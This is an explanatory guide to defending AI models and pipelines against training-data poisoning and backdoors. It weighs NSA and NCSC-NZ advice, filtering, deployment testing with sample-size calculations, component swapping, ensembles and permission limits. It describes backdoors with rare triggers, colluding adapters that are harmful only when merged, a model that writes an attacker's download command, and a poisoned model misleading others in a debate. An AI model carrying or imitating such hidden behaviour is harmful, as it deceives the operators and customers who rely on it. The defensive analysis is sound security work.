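A provenance record lists where each dataset and model came from and who has changed it since. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends a signed record that people can add to but not alter, with each new version of the data signed by whoever made the change. Agencies from eight countries also give advice on models in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre released in March 2026. They recommend a register of model versions that the operator has tested and approved, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists a system's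 components.

These records depend on hashes, short codes that software calculates from a file and that change if the file changes. If the makers of a dataset publish a hash for each web page in it, users can discard every page that no longer matches. This stops split-view attacks through expired domains. According to the NSA, buying enough domains to poison a dataset can cost as little as $60 and often costs about $1,000. Checking hashes is also cheap, but users lose pages that their owners edited for innocent reasons.

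NCSC-NZ warns that a matching hash does not reveal changes made before publication. A signature on a model's weights has the same limit. Ordinary web crawls are even harder to check, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with. Suppliers can certify their data, but the NSA asks them to certify only that it contains no *known* compromised material.

Records of each model's training sources are most useful after someone has discovered a poisoned source. An operator with ten models can then look up which ones used that source and withdraw those first, instead of having to suspect all ten. The main drawback is the work of keeping the records complete, including for base models and synthetic data that a supplier got from someone else.

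### Where the official advice falls short

The NSA suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model forgets them, provided there are few of them. This advice predates the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. Adding clean data should help against a general bias, but much less against a rare trigger that the clean data doesn't contain. A developer who knew the trigger could add clean examples that contain it, but could also search the data for it.

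The NSA also suggests that abrupt changes in performance are more likely to come from an attack, and slow ones from data drift, the gradual change in the inputs a model receives after its release. This test may work when someone tampers with a system already in use. But if the model was poisoned before the operator received it, its average performance may never change, and a backdoor tied to a rare trigger would affect too few answers to change the average.

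### Filtering the data

Filtering can help even if it misses some of the poison. Suppose a million documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter removes 90% of the poison and 1% of the clean text. The developer loses about 10,000 good documents, and 25 poisoned ones remain. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, so the filter would probably prevent one. An attacker could respond by planting ten times as many documents, which would be harder but still possible.

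The assumed 90% is optimistic for poison that resembles normal text. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, a filtering model with a full description of the attack flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. At that rate, about 235 of the 250 documents would remain. The NSA calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe a method.

For web crawls, the NSA recommends looking for consensus, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if it appears with that picture on many websites. An attacker then has to control many sites instead of one, but the developer loses true information that only one site has published. Counting sites could also mislead, because a network such as Pravda republishes the same material on many of its own sites. Developers would have to count independent owners, which is much harder to automate.

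NCSC-NZ also advises operators to keep outside data on an isolated system until they have scanned it. This delays the work but can stop malicious code from spreading. It gives less protection against poison made of ordinary sentences, which pass a scan for malicious code and affect a model only when it trains on them.

### Testing the system that will run

Testing models separately can miss a combined harm, so the most direct check is to test the merged model or pipeline that customers will use. Ding's colluding adapters, for example, were harmful only when both were loaded. Ding tried to detect them individually with a method that compares an adapter's weight changes with those made by safety training. The colluding adapters' scores mostly fell between those of a benign and a harmful adapter, with no clear gap where a threshold could be set.

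The test has to include situations in which harm could appear. Ding's merged models refused at most 1.9% of harmless requests, about as few as the original models did, so an operator who tried only everyday tasks would have approved them.

Small differences between the tested system and the deployed one can also change how the models behave. In the TrojanMerge experiment, the effect of the tampered models depended on the merge settings, and the student model that had picked up a preference for wolves mostly lost it when the researchers removed the default system prompt. The test should therefore use the same weights, merge settings, system prompts and tools as the deployed system. In a pipeline, the later models should receive the earlier models' real messages rather than examples the tester wrote.

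Suppose the system causes harm in a share $p$ of runs and the tester makes $n$ independent runs. The chance of seeing no harm is $(1-p)^n$. To exclude a harm rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when $p$ is 0.01:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The tester therefore needs 299 runs without a harmful result, or 473 if the plan allows for one. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a harmful result. Hu and Wang calculate that after only 50 attempts without a successful attack, the true rate could still be as high as 7.1%.

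The result holds only for the conditions the tester sampled from. If a backdoor responds to invoices in Portuguese, 299 runs on English invoices provide no evidence about it. Repeating one prompt 299 times measures behaviour on that prompt alone. An operator who handles invoices in three languages, from both private customers and companies, has six conditions. Excluding a 1% harm rate in each takes $6 \times 299 = 1{,}794$ clean runs. Those runs still don't cover any condition the operator didn't think of, such as a future date.

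A reviewer also has to judge the results, which takes about 25 hours for 299 runs at five minutes each. The operator has to repeat the test whenever a component changes. Comparing results with stored reference answers would save time, but NCSC-NZ warns that the comparison is useless if the reference data are poisoned too.

### Replacing one component at a time

If the system causes harm, the operator can look for the source by replacing one component at a time with a trusted one. A system with three components requires testing four configurations, the original and three versions with one replacement each. If two poisoned components cause harm only together, replacing either one stops the harm, and the operator learns that both contribute.

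Ding's control merges are a small test of this kind. Replacing either colluding adapter with the honest coding adapter removed most of the harm. Ding also tested the coding adapter alone, and it caused about as much harm as remained after one of the replacements. Without that baseline, the remaining harm would look suspicious. A replacement can itself affect safety, so the operator needs a baseline for it too.

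Replacing one component at a time doesn't reveal the poisoned ones when either of two is enough to cause the harm. The harm continues whichever one the operator replaces, so neither appears responsible. The operator can find them by starting with only trusted components and swapping in each original component on its own. For ten components, running both tests takes 22 configurations, including the fully original and fully trusted systems.

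Even these 22 can miss a cause, for example when components A and B cause harm together and so do C and D. Replacing any one of the four leaves the other pair intact, and adding any one to a trusted system causes no harm. To be sure of finding every such pattern, the operator has to test every combination of original and trusted components, which is $2^k$ configurations for $k$ components.

| Components | Original plus single replacements | All combinations | Runs for all combinations at 299 each |
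|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 2,392 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 9,568 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 306,176 |

The last column assumes that the harm is rare. If the operator already has an input that causes harm in 60% of runs, ten runs would show the harm at least once 99.99% of the time, and testing every combination of ten components ten times would take 10,240 runs. Testing every pair of adapters on a public site would take many more, because the operator only has to test the components it has installed.

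The full test still depends on finding trusted replacements. A replacement that learned from the same poisoned source as the original may behave just as badly, which would make it look as if the original was not the cause. The test also can't trace the source of a harm that nobody has managed to trigger.

### Suppliers with separate data

An operator can also have several models do the same job and compare their answers, which both sets of official guidance recommend under the name "ensemble methods". A poisoned model should then stand out if most of the others are clean.

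Suppose each of three models has a 5% chance of carrying poison that makes it approve fraudulent payments, and the majority decides. If the three models became poisoned independently, the chance that at least two are poisoned is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7%. If all three learned from the same source, they are either all clean or all poisoned, and the chance stays at 5%. Buying from three companies therefore helps only to the extent that their data differ. The operator may have no way to check this, since most developers keep their training data secret and two products may be adapted from the same base model.

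Voting also requires that the models answer separately, which an operator can ensure by collecting all the answers before any model sees another's. Otherwise a poisoned model can mislead the others, as the trained insider did in the debate experiment. Comparing answers works best for decisions such as whether to approve a payment. Summaries of the same article from two unpoisoned models can differ in many ways, so a poisoned one may not stand out.

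Running three models costs about three times as much as running one, and someone has to deal with the cases where their outputs differ. NCSC-NZ accepts that using several models may not be practical where the risk is low.

### Limits on what agents may do

Restricting an agent's permissions can prevent harm even when every test has missed the poison. NCSC-NZ recommends giving software only the permissions its task requires. For an AI system, this could mean barring a model that reads outside documents from sending messages, and letting the model that sends messages write only to approved addresses. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining made agents write a download command, which would have failed on a machine that could not connect to the attacker's address.

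Ordinary software outside the models must enforce the limits, because a poisoned model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. The limits must also apply to the system as a whole. If each of ten agents may pay out up to £1,000 without approval, together they can pay out £10,000 while each stays within its limit. A cap on their combined daily payments would stop this.

Permissions don't prevent harm that an agent can cause while doing its normal job. The poisoned summariser is allowed to write summaries, and a loan model is allowed to reject applicants. An operator can require a person to approve important decisions, but 200 approvals a day at two minutes each would take that person nearly seven hours. The approver may also be relying on a summary from the same pipeline, in which case they need access to the original documents to have a real chance of noticing a problem.
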